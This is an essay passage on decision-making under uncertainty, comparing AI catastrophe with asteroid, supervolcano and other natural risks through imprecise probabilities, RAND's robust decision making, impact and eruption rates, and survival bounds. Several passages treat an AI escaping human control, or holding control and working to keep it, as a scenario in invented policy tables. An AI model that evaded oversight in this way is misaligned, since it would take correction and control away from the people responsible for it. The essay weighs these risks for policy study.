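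The lesson for policy is to consider related measures together. Taking both bets is better than refusing both on every function, so a government that considered them as a package could not refuse it under any of the three rules. The risk of refusing both is greater when ministries decide separately, as when one rejects a measure that would pay off if AI is safe and another, years later, rejects one that would pay off if it isn't.

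### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White objected that learning something apparently irrelevant can make a range wider. Suppose someone knows nothing about a claim, so her credence in it ranges from 0 to 100%. A friend who knows whether it is true paints over a fair coin. He writes the claim on heads if it is true and on tails if it is false, and writes its denial on the other side. He tosses the coin in front of her, and it lands with the claim facing up.

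Before the toss, her credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so her credence in heads has to match her credence in the claim. The usual answer is that her credence in heads also widens to 0 to 100%, which philosophers call *dilation*. It would have widened in the same way if the denial had landed face up, so she knew before the toss that this would happen. White thought her credence should therefore have been that wide from the start.

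Defenders have a fairly good answer to the charge of inconsistency, which is that the painted side she sees is relevant to whether the coin landed heads. If the claim were "you have won the lottery", seeing it face up would make her nearly certain of tails. An avatar who gives the claim 80% moves to 80% for heads if the claim lands face up and to 20% if the denial does. These two values average 50%, as they do for every avatar. The two outcomes also leave her with different sets of probability functions, even though the range for heads is the same.

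It doesn't remove the practical problem. Suppose she follows the worst-case rule, and before looking at the coin she can pay 40p for a ticket worth £1 on heads. The ticket is worth 50p to her, so she gains 10p by buying it. If she looks first, the ticket's lowest value falls to zero and she won't buy it. She would therefore pay up to 10p to avoid looking. Elga's errata note that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. A safety agency that followed the rule could end up paying not to see a test result.

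Dilation also means that the width of a range doesn't indicate how much evidence it is based on. Her range for heads was narrow because of what she knew about coins, and it widened when she learned more. Similarly, if two equally reliable experts contradict each other about AI, the resulting range may be wide even though there is a large amount of evidence.

### Where do the endpoints come from?

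Anyone who objects that an estimate of 10% is arbitrary can make the same objection to both endpoints of a range of 2% to 30%. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness and argues that this also avoids Elga's objection. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but many men are clearly bald and many clearly aren't. Similarly, 10% might clearly belong in the range and 99% clearly fall outside it, even if the range has no sharp endpoints.

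That is a reasonable description of belief, but a policy analyst still has to choose numbers. Often the exact endpoint won't matter. In the invented comparison, the ranking of the risks still holds if the AI floor is lowered from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but not if it is lowered to 1 in 4,000. The analyst should report that the ranking changes at 1 in 3,000 and let critics argue about that figure.

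She can't escape the problem by including every possible starting opinion, because then she would never learn from evidence. If the pessimist and the optimist allowed all prior odds on their two models, their range would run from 0.1% to 50% and stay there whatever they observed. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Walley's answer was to exclude the opinions that evidence moves least. For example, someone with an unfamiliar coin could give every starting opinion the weight of two imaginary tosses, which could have landed either way. Her range for the chance of heads would start at 0 to 100% and, after 24 heads in a row, narrow to between 24/26 and 26/26, or 92% to 100%. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids inertia. Walley's method still needs repeated observations to narrow the range, though, and nobody has a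 series of AI transitions to count.

Forecasters also need a reason to report the endpoints of their ranges honestly. The Brier score rewards a forecaster for stating her real credence, but Mahtani cites an argument by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no strictly proper rule of this kind exists for ranges. Without a penalty for width, a forecaster could always say "0 to 100%" and never be wrong. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) adapts ordinary scoring rules to cover every distribution in a forecaster's set, in order to address this problem.

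### Ranges that permit anything

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out in 2020 that maximality may give little guidance to someone who cares about all the effects of her actions. He compared two charities, the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving lives with bed nets may change population growth, which may affect natural resources, technology and even the chance of human extinction. Some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favor the bed nets and others favor the wishes, so under maximality a donor may choose either charity. Many readers will conclude that something is wrong with the theory.

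The same thing can happen with a pause in AI development. Suppose someone's credence that a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe runs from 45% to 65%, and the possible benefit and harm are equally large. She can reasonably support or oppose the pause. If a few thousand more people then sign a letter in favour, her range might move to 46% to 66%, and either position would still be reasonable. The same evidence would move a Bayesian with a credence of exactly 50% from indifference to support.

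Defenders reply that ranges are wide only where knowledge is poor. No reasonable probability function makes walking blindfolded into traffic safer than staying out of it, so maximality rules that out. Defenders also say that when probabilities don't settle a choice, people can decide on other grounds, such as a duty not to endanger others without their consent. Deciding that way is better than inventing a number, but it gives officials wide discretion in the decisions they most need to justify to the public.

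Maximality is more helpful when a policy passes its test. If a measure beats the alternatives on every probability function in the set, the official can defend it to anyone whose credences lie within the range, sceptic or pessimist. This comes close to the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor demand, and it still uses AI probabilities. A measure that does better only if AI is very dangerous would fail the test, and the official would have to persuade the sceptics to raise their lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

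## The case for planning without probabilities: deep uncertainty

An official who uses probability ranges must still choose their endpoints, and sceptics and pessimists may never agree on them. Analysts of *deep uncertainty* instead start with the policies and bring in probabilities late, if at all.

### From Knight to deep uncertainty

Knight (1921) drew the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which has no place in de Finetti's view, to explain business profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he argued that measurable risk was in effect not uncertainty at all. He reasoned that if firms knew the chance of every outcome, they could treat losses as a fixed cost, and competition would leave them no profit. Profit therefore had to come from uncertainty that nobody could measure.

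He separated three kinds of probability:

- *A priori* probability, which people work out from equally likely cases, such as the faces of a die.
- *Statistical* probability, which they get by counting similar cases, such as fires in buildings.
- *Estimates*, for which they have no valid way of grouping cases. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory.

A rate for supereruptions is of the second kind, and Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is much closer to the third. Knight divided these two kinds less sharply than people often suppose. He thought they differed only in degree, because nothing is absolutely unique and any case can be put in a class if similarity is defined loosely enough. He also accepted that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the colours were equally likely. He added that people in business also judge how good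 their estimates are, and act as much on that confidence as on the estimates themselves.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), of the American research organisation RAND, treated this sort of uncertainty as a problem for policy analysis. They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The definition is broader than Knight's because disagreement alone is enough to meet it. AI meets it for all three, since people disagree about whether more capable systems will escape control, how likely that is, and how bad a future would be in which humans survive but are no longer in charge.

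When probabilities are unknown, analysts usually get estimates from experts and average over the outcomes. Lempert and colleagues object that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. They also expect each side in a political dispute to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants.

### How robust decision making works

Their alternative, *robust decision making*, grew out of work at RAND in the early 1990s. According to Lempert and Popper, they had been studying climate change and the move of eastern Europe's communist countries to market economies, while Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could inform policy. The method has five steps:

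1. List the available policies, the facts nobody is sure of, and the ways in which different people would judge success.
2. Build models that connect them, and run every policy through hundreds to millions of possible futures.
3. Score each policy in each future by its *regret*, which is the gap between its result and the best result that any policy on the list could have achieved there.
4. Search for the conditions in which each policy does badly, and use them to design better policies.
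5. Prefer a policy with small regret across a wide range of futures, even if it is the best in none of them.

The model's purpose is to find weaknesses. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with using a model to describe a single best-estimate future.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. Their model simulated a varied population of energy users. They could not run every combination of uncertain values, so they used 1,611 to represent the rest and then concentrated on the five quantities that most affected the choice of policy. Combining the policies could beat the tax alone if users had different preferences and either the technologies gave increasing returns as they spread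 or people learned about them by adopting them.

Robalino and Lempert then reintroduced probabilities by mapping how likely severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics would have to be for each policy to perform best. The combination performed best when both probabilities were moderate or large. Someone who refused to give an exact probability for either could still use the map if she could say roughly where her estimates fell on it.

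Robust policies are often *adaptive*, meaning they change as information comes in. When Lempert and colleagues applied their method to sustainable development over the twenty-first century, no fixed strategy was robust, so they turned to strategies that set milestones and changed course later.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

The largest official comparison of AI with natural hazards follows this tradition. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which directed the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment covering the next 30 years. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). This is narrower than Ord's definition, but the Act also covers catastrophes that would only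 set civilisation back.

RAND researchers, Lempert among them, carried out the work. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, summarise six hazards in a table that gives quality of evidence its own column. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.) In shortened form, the table's columns on likelihood and evidence read:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
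| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain"; depends on human decisions, among much else | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | 30 m across: every 100 years or so; 300 m: every 100,000 years; 3,000 m: every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; limited on when, where and with what global effects |
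| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Pandemics | No figure; human behaviour makes them likelier, and science could make them less severe | Strong that natural ones will increase, little on laboratory accidents or engineered diseases |

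The supereruption figure is about 1 in 150 per century, close to Ord's 1 in 200. Unlike Ord, Willis and colleagues do not estimate the chance that an eruption or impact would end in existential catastrophe. They report low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to extinction or the collapse of civilisation, for asteroids as much as for AI.

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not centring the assessment on probabilities. The first is lack of evidence. AI risk is entirely new, supereruptions are rare and happened in the distant past, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Structured elicitation, in which experts give probabilities by a set procedure, would probably fall short for such risks. Willis and colleagues would have low confidence in probabilities from any source for the foreseeable future.

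The second reason is that the hazards arise in such different ways, and the evidence about them is so different in kind, that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". For every hazard, the researchers instead ask how it could come about, what it would do to lives, ecosystems, societies and human capabilities, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. The answers show which steps in a chain of events people understand and where they could interrupt it.

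These are better reasons for publishing other information alongside a probability than for omitting the probability. A reader who sees "every 10 million years" beside "deeply uncertain" can tell that the evidence differs, but not which hazard deserves more attention. The researchers also cannot avoid judging likelihood in words. They list the risk from AI over the next decade as "increasing" in one table, but write in their summary that the uncertainties make it difficult to determine the change with any confidence. Both statements may be defensible, but a rough number with a wide range would have shown how they are compatible.

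### What RAND recommends when the evidence is poor

Willis and colleagues use evidence quality to decide how to plan. They use their own qualitative judgement to place the hazards on a chart, where the horizontal axis shows geographic extent and the vertical axis shows quality of evidence, with the poorest at the top.

Small asteroids and the local effects of eruptions are in the lower left corner, where the evidence is good and the damage regional. The recommended response is ordinary emergency planning, such as evacuation and civil defence. Large asteroids and natural pandemics are in the lower right, where the evidence is still fairly good but the effects are global, so governments need to plan together.

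Unaligned artificial general intelligence is at the top right, and deliberate pandemics and dangerous climate thresholds are also near the top. For these, Willis and colleagues recommend imagining a wide variety of futures, testing strategies against them, running games and exercises with policymakers, and adjusting plans as information arrives. They also want a coordinated programme of federal research, though they expect some uncertainty to remain regardless of the findings. Across all the hazards, they favour a portfolio with as many measures as possible that each help against several hazards.

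They warn against looking for solutions only where it is easiest to look. But they also advise drawing up plans where there is adequate evidence, which means evacuation plans for small asteroids and mostly scenarios and research for AI. This difference is sensible if nobody knows what an AI plan should contain, but it is not a ranking of the dangers.

### Which AI policies do well across the range?

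The RAND assessment lists several ways to reduce AI risk. Developers could build safer systems, monitor them after release, and keep the ability to modify or withdraw them. People could keep control of decisions in high-risk areas. Governments could oversee particular uses, or AI development could pause until safety protocols exist. The assessment lists no way to make an AI catastrophe less severe once it has begun, and it marks response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible outcomes are too uncertain.

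Willis and colleagues did not model these policies, but an invented example shows what the results might look like. Suppose there are three possible futures, in which AI is safe, causes serious accidents, or escapes human control. The table gives the total loss under each policy, including the policy's own cost and any benefits of AI that it delays. The regret is in brackets.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI causes accidents | AI escapes control |
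| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 20 (12) | 100 (70) |
| Monitor and withdraw faulty systems | 2 (2) | 8 (0) | 90 (60) |
| Pause now | 15 (15) | 16 (8) | 30 (0) |

Monitoring has little downside if AI is safe and helps a good deal if AI causes accidents, so it is easy to recommend to people with very different views. The same is true of incident reporting and keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. A pause would help greatly if AI would otherwise escape control, but it would have a large downside if AI is safe.

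But monitoring looks robust mostly because it is cheap. In the third future it reduces the loss only from 100 to 90. A government could adopt every measure that sceptics and pessimists both accept and still be almost as exposed to the outcome that worries the pessimists most. The same doubt applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's list of policies that suit a range of risk estimates.

The next step in the method is to look for a better policy. Suppose the government monitors now and prepares to pause if it sees a warning sign. The loss might then be 3 if AI is safe, 9 if it causes accidents, and 35 if it would escape control but gives a warning first. The regret is 5 or less in each case, so this adaptive policy does well in all three. But a system might escape control without warning, and then the loss would be 92 and the regret 62.

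Finding that exception is useful, because it tells officials what to investigate. It also tells them which probability they need. Let *q* be the chance that AI escapes control without warning, and suppose for simplicity that AI is otherwise safe. Pausing now saves 62 units in the first case and costs an extra 12 in the second, so it has the lower expected loss only if

62*q* > 12(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 12/74, or about 16%

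Officials who all put the chance of AI catastrophe well below 16% can choose the adaptive policy without agreeing on a number. If some officials put it at 5% and others at 30%, they still have to debate the probability.

### How weights come back in

Anyone who prefers the policy that does acceptably in the *most* futures has to count them, and the count depends on who drew up the list. Say that a regret of 10 or less is acceptable, and return to the first three policies. Monitoring is acceptable if AI is safe or causes accidents, and a pause is acceptable if AI causes accidents or escapes control. Two analysts each generate 1,000 futures:

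| | Safe | Accidents | Escapes control | Monitoring acceptable in | Pause acceptable in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First analyst | 600 | 300 | 100 | 900 | 400 |
| Second analyst | 100 | 300 | 600 | 400 | 900 |

Neither analyst has stated a probability, but each has chosen as if all the futures she considered were equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to a 1972 paper by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who noticed that their measure of robustness gave the same answers as assigning equal probabilities and scoring acceptable outcomes 1 and all others 0.

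The result also depends on how much regret counts as "acceptable." If the limit rises from 10 to 15, a pause becomes acceptable in every future. If it falls to 7, a pause is acceptable only when AI escapes control. As far as Mogensen and Thorstad know, the method's developers give no rule for setting the limit.

An analyst can avoid counting by choosing the policy whose greatest regret is smallest, a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage that Lempert and colleagues drew on. Here the rule favors a pause, whose greatest regret is 15, against 60 for monitoring. If she drops the third future, the rule favors monitoring, whose greatest regret is then 2, against 15 for a pause. The choice therefore depends on whether the third future is plausible enough to include.

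Lempert and colleagues call a future plausible if no available information refutes it, and they advise analysts to include doubtful cases at first because leaving out an important future is the worse mistake. This test works reasonably well for economic growth, where a century of data makes some rates hard to believe. It excludes very little for AI, because nobody can refute a future in which AI kills everyone within a few years, or one in which a pause by careful developers lets reckless ones take the lead and causes the catastrophe. If analysts include enough futures, every policy will fail in at least one of them.

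Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers rarely find a policy that does well in every future, and that choosing one implicitly treats the futures where it fails as unimportant. They want people to see what those failures look like before they choose, which is an advantage over relying on an unexplained estimate of 10%. But treating a disastrous future as unimportant usually means thinking it is unlikely.

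### Mogensen and Thorstad's defence

The underlying rule, which Mogensen and Thorstad call *robust satisficing*, is to choose the option that gives a good enough result across the widest range of possibilities. They find the motive for it attractive, since a policy that is best on someone's preferred probabilities may be disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't rule out, and it seems unwise to ignore all the others. They think the usual rules for imprecise probabilities give too much weight to one or two extreme members of the set of probability assignments.

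They offer a partial answer to the objection that counting the futures in which a policy does well brings probabilities back. The analyst could instead count the probability functions on which the policy has an acceptable expected result. A probability measure has to range over possibilities of which exactly one is true. But on one view of imprecise belief, no single function in the set is correct, because the right response to poor evidence is the whole set. On that view, the share of the set that supports a policy is not the probability that the policy is right.

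Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this answer is. Writers on deep uncertainty often say that the probabilities are *unknown*, which suggests that one function is correct. The answer also fails for the more common version of the method, which counts futures, since exactly one future will happen. Even where the answer succeeds, it shows only that the weights are not probabilities. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and the two analysts could disagree about probability functions just as they did about futures.

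The defence of "good enough" is more successful. It treats each probability function as a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon tax and subsidy to a tax alone, and 40% prefer the tax. If someone adds a second mixture with a slightly larger subsidy, the 60% may split evenly, and the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each mixture. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one mixture would also vote for the other, and the tax would lose. Looking for policies that are acceptable under many probability functions, rather than best under many, avoids the split in the same way. This would matter for AI, where a proposal such as licensing can have a dozen similar versions.

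Mogensen and Thorstad argue against using regret to decide which policies are acceptable, although RAND's analysts commonly do. One difficulty is that a policy's regret depends on which other policies it is compared with. If a new policy cut the loss from an uncontrollable AI to 10, the regret of a pause in that future would rise from 0 to 20. The pause would no longer count as acceptable, even though it would prevent as much harm as before.

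Mogensen and Thorstad note that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made with this method, so the case for it has to rest largely on intuitions about good decisions. Critics fault forecasters of AI catastrophe for similarly lacking a track record.

### Dividing a budget between asteroids and AI

Planning without probabilities is hardest when two hazards compete for the same money. By RAND's figures, the chance of an impact by an asteroid about 3 kilometres across is roughly 1 in 100,000 per century. Suppose one programme would halve that chance, and another, at the same price, would cut the chance of an equally bad AI catastrophe by 1% of its current value. The asteroid programme would reduce the risk by 1 in 200,000 per century, and the AI programme would reduce it by more if the chance of AI catastrophe is above 1 in 2,000 per century.

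A government that can afford only one programme and chooses the asteroid programme is therefore acting as if the AI risk were below 1 in 2,000, unless it has another reason, as it well may. Engineers can test a spacecraft that deflects asteroids, and NASA has already tried one approach, whereas the claim that an AI programme would cut the risk by a hundredth could be badly wrong. But doubting the AI programme means lowering the estimate of what it would achieve, which is also a judgement about probability.

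Willis and colleagues' portfolio would reduce the conflict by favouring measures that work against many hazards, such as stronger public institutions, civil defence and a more resilient society. Most of these measures help people survive and rebuild, so they would be valuable after an eruption, an impact, a nuclear war or an accident in which AI brought down the power grid. They would do much less against an AI system that had taken control and was working to keep it. A budget built around them therefore gives the least protection against the AI catastrophe that pessimists fear most, even though nobody has said it is improbable.

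## How much of a natural-hazard rate is measured

In the budget example, only the AI programme seemed to need a guess about probability. But every estimate of extinction from a natural hazard also includes a part that nobody has observed, because it is the product of two numbers:

risk of extinction = chance that the hazard strikes × chance of extinction if it does

The second number is the *conditional probability of extinction*. Scientists estimate the first number from craters, telescope observations, rocks and ice, but they have no such record for the second because humanity has never gone extinct.

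### How often large asteroids hit the Earth

Weather and moving crust have erased most of the Earth's craters, so researchers count those on the Moon, work out what size of asteroid made each one, and scale up for the Earth's larger area. Astronomers also use telescope surveys to estimate how many asteroids cross the Earth's path and how often one would hit. *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025) compares the two methods for asteroids at least 1 kilometre across. The surveys imply one impact on the Earth every 650,000 years. The craters imply one on the Moon every 7.7 million years, which scales to one on the Earth every 570,000 years because the Earth is a target about 13.4 times as large. The two estimates are close even though the methods have quite different weaknesses.

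In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), Nugent, Andersen and colleagues used the survey method for asteroids over 140 metres. They simulated 5 million asteroids with realistic orbits and calculated their paths over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, so the chance for any one asteroid is 3/(5,000,000 × 150), or 4 in a billion per year. By mid-2023 astronomers had found 10,502 asteroids of this size, which Nugent and colleagues took to be 46% of the total. That gives about 22,800 asteroids and one impact every 11,000 years.

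Even this calculation involves judgement. Nobody can count the asteroids that telescopes have missed, and the 46% is an average of three published estimates that range from 38% to 55%. The calculation also relies on only three hits. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which would put the average gap between impacts at 3,800 to 53,000 years. Six students did the calculation as a semester project, and a longer computer run would narrow that range.

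Researchers extrapolate from small impacts to huge ones using a *size-frequency law*, which describes how quickly asteroids become rarer as size increases. On the figures above, an asteroid seven times as wide hits about 60 times less often, so the rate falls roughly with the square of the diameter. If that pattern continued up to 10 kilometres, an asteroid that wide would hit about every 65 million years. One did hit 66 million years ago and probably killed the dinosaurs, but a single event can't confirm a rate. The figure Ord used works out to one every 150 million years.

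Published rates for the sizes in between are not very consistent either. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid 3 kilometres across hits about every 10 million years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites an estimate of one every 6 million years for asteroids at least 5 kilometres across, although larger asteroids should hit less often. These rates are accurate to within a factor of ten, but sometimes not much more accurate than that.

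For the coming century, the average rate matters less than how many large asteroids are still undiscovered. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, in its *Newsletter December 2026*, counts 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and lists 2,221 objects with some chance, usually very low, of hitting the Earth. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) says that astronomers have found more than 95% of near-Earth asteroids over 1 kilometre, about 40% of those between 140 metres and 1 kilometre, and about 10% of those between 45 and 140 metres. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) gives a lower figure of 88% for those over 1 kilometre.

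If 88% of these asteroids have been discovered rather than 95%, the undiscovered share is 12% rather than 5%, more than twice as large. Assuming that none of the known asteroids will hit and that the missing ones have typical orbits, the chance of an impact by one over 1 kilometre in the next hundred years is about 1 in 130,000 if 5% are missing and about 1 in 54,000 if 12% are. Ord's figure was 1 in 120,000.

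His estimate of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets, 1 in 1,000,000, is about an eighth of that. If nearly all of the risk comes from asteroids over 1 kilometre, he was in effect assuming that about one such impact in eight would cause existential catastrophe. Evidence for an eighth rather than a half or a fiftieth is hard to find. Nugent and colleagues point out that researchers have too little data to validate models of an impact's global effects, and have to rely on data from old impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. Willis and colleagues expect that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would cause human extinction unless people had prepared well ahead, while other researchers think some people would survive.

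### How often supervolcanoes erupt

Willis and colleagues list estimates of the average time between supereruptions ranging from 14,300 to 714,000 years, a fiftyfold difference. The estimates differ mainly because geologists correct in different ways for eruptions missing from the rock record, whose deposits later events have buried or worn away.

Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, started from a database of 1,379 eruptions in the last 100,000 years. The recorded magnitudes clustered on whole numbers, which suggested that geologists had rounded them, so the team grouped the eruptions into wide bands. The record of older eruptions was also incomplete. For all but the largest eruptions, the team used only the recent period in which the record seemed complete, and they chose the start of that period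 by eye. They thought that this would work better than a statistical test because they could take into account how people had recorded eruptions.

For the largest eruptions, they used the full 100,000-year record. They found only four around magnitude 8, the threshold for a supereruption, but the trend in smaller eruptions suggested about three times as many. They concluded that several, perhaps eight, have yet to be identified. They then fitted a smooth curve by Bayesian methods, starting from a deliberately vague prior, and estimated one supereruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years.

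Their frequency-based rate is therefore also a credence. (They define a supereruption by mass, as at least a trillion tonnes. At the density they give for magma, that is about 400 cubic kilometres of molten rock, so their rate includes eruptions too small to count under a threshold of 1,000.)

Polar ice provides a separate estimate of how often supereruptions occur. Large eruptions release sulphur, and matching sulphur layers in Greenland and Antarctica show that it spread around the world. Willis and colleagues describe a study of these layers by Jiamei Lin and others, which found three supereruptions between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago, including two that geologists have never identified in rock. Lin's team estimated an average gap of 14,300 years between supereruptions. Like the asteroid calculation, this estimate depends on three events, but researchers can't get more eruptions by running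 a calculation for longer.

Willis and colleagues settle on 15,000 years. The rate is much less certain for eruptions as large as that of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Rougier and colleagues put the average gap between eruptions of that size at 60,000 to 6 million years.

### What a 1 in 10,000 risk assumes about survival

One supereruption every 15,000 years is a rate of 6.7 in 100,000 per year, or about 1 in 150 per century. Ord's 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe then implies that about one supereruption in 67 ends in one:

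(1/10,000) ÷ (1/150) = 150/10,000 ≈ 1/67

If the 1 in 10,000 is held fixed, the implied share changes a great deal with the eruption rate:

| Average gap between eruptions | Chance per century | Share that must end in existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14,300 years (ice cores) | 1 in 143 | 1.4% |
| 15,000 years (Willis and colleagues) | 1 in 150 | 1.5% |
| 48,000 years (Rougier and colleagues, upper end) | 1 in 480 | 4.8% |
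| 714,000 years (longest estimate) | 1 in 7,140 | 71% |
| 60,000 years (Toba-sized only) | 1 in 600 | 6% |
| 6 million years (Toba-sized only) | 1 in 60,000 | 600%, which is impossible |

As the last row shows, if only eruptions like Toba are dangerous and they are as rare as the upper end of the range suggests, Ord's estimate is too high even if every one is fatal.

Toba is the best evidence of how deadly a supereruption would be. Early researchers thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, and in one climate model the world cooled by 8 to 17°C. Later work points to a milder event. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and in a newer model temperatures fell by less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where humans lived.

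Willis and colleagues expect that a supereruption today would cause hundreds of millions to billions of deaths over the longer term, mainly from lost harvests, but they have low confidence in this estimate. They found little rigorous research on the death toll and describe most of the available numbers as speculative. Even billions of deaths would not be extinction, and it is also uncertain whether the survivors could rebuild. The 1 in 67 figure is a judgement that takes all of these uncertainties into account.

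### The survival bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask how high the total risk of extinction from natural causes could have been, given that humans are still here. Because they bound the total instead of estimating each hazard separately, their result covers hazards that nobody has thought of, as well as asteroids and volcanoes.

Suppose that the extinction rate per year, μ, is constant. The chance of surviving *t* years is then

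P(survive *t* years) = e^(−μ*t*)

The oldest widely accepted fossils of modern humans are about 200,000 years old. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−14.3), or less than 1 in a million, so a rate that high is almost impossible to believe. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance is e^(−2.3), or about 1 in 10, which is unlikely but believable.

A longer record gives a tighter limit:

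| Starting point | Years survived | Annual rate at which survival has a 1 in 10 chance | Annual rate at which it has a 1 in a million chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

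The last row is weaker evidence about the risk to any one species. Several human species, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, died out during those 2 million years, and the genus survived because other branches did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compare their limits with extinction rates among mammals. The highest of these is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly chance of 1 in 560,000 for a single species. That is well below the limits based on 200,000 years but above the tightest limit, 1 in 870,000, so the comparison supports the looser limits better.

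The survival record also limits the share of supereruptions that could cause extinction. If supereruptions occur every 15,000 years and extinction from all natural causes is rarer than once in 87,000 years, that share is at most 15,000/87,000, or 17%. With the limit of 1 in 870,000, the maximum falls to 1.7%. Ord's implied 1.5% is just below that, although his figure includes outcomes other than extinction.

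### A bound is not an estimate

All these numbers are upper bounds, so it is a mistake to write that natural extinction has "a 1 in 87,000 chance per year" as if that were an estimate. Survival alone gives no lower limit on the rate. If the true rate were 1 in 100 million per year, humans would have had a 99.8% chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the record fits that rate even better than it fits 1 in 87,000.

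The probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 depends on the prior as well as on the 1 in 10 chance of surviving at that rate. It is 10% for someone who starts out treating all rates as equally likely, but about 0.6% for someone who starts out giving equal weight to each tenfold range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000.

Over a century, the tightest bound is about 1 in 8,700, and Ord's estimate for all natural risks is 1 in 10,000. If his estimate covered only extinction, it would be close to the highest rate that fits comfortably with the longest record, and the true risk could be far lower.

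### Can survivors trust their own record?

The survival bound faces the same objection as the collider argument, since nobody could have observed that humans had gone extinct. This is an *observer selection effect*, and *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that each of 200 planets had a 50% chance of a past catastrophe, and that 100 were struck. Observers later arose on all 100 planets that escaped but on only 10 of those struck. They would therefore find a past catastrophe on 10 of the 110 planets with observers, or 9%, when the true chance was 50%. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this missing part of the record the *anthropic shadow*.

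The anthropic shadow affects only evidence that a catastrophe would have left no one to see. Lunar craters are a useful check because an impact on the Moon doesn't harm people on Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the Earth's age to check the rate of disasters that would destroy whole planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.

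Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far selection could distort their bound. They assumed that early humans needed some further development, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record, and they tried four models of how long it took. In the simplest, the development happens by chance, with the same probability each year. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the likelihood of the record at rate μ rises only from e^(−μ*t*) to

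(1 + μ*t*) × e^(−μ*t*)

At a rate of 1 in 87,000, this raises the likelihood from 10% to 33%. A likelihood of 10% now corresponds to a rate of about 1 in 53,000, and the near-certain limit moves only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

The effect is small because a high extinction rate would favour species that developed quickly. If species like ours typically lasted 1,000 years, the few that developed science before going extinct would mostly have done so within the first thousand years or so. Their history would be much shorter than our 200,000 years.

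The bound fails if humans could not have produced scientists in under 200,000 years, because every scientist would then see at least that long a record, however dangerous the world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be roughly 1 in 500 million, and they think it overconfident to say that rapid development was even less likely than that. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. This is a good argument, but it depends on a judgement about how human history might have gone.

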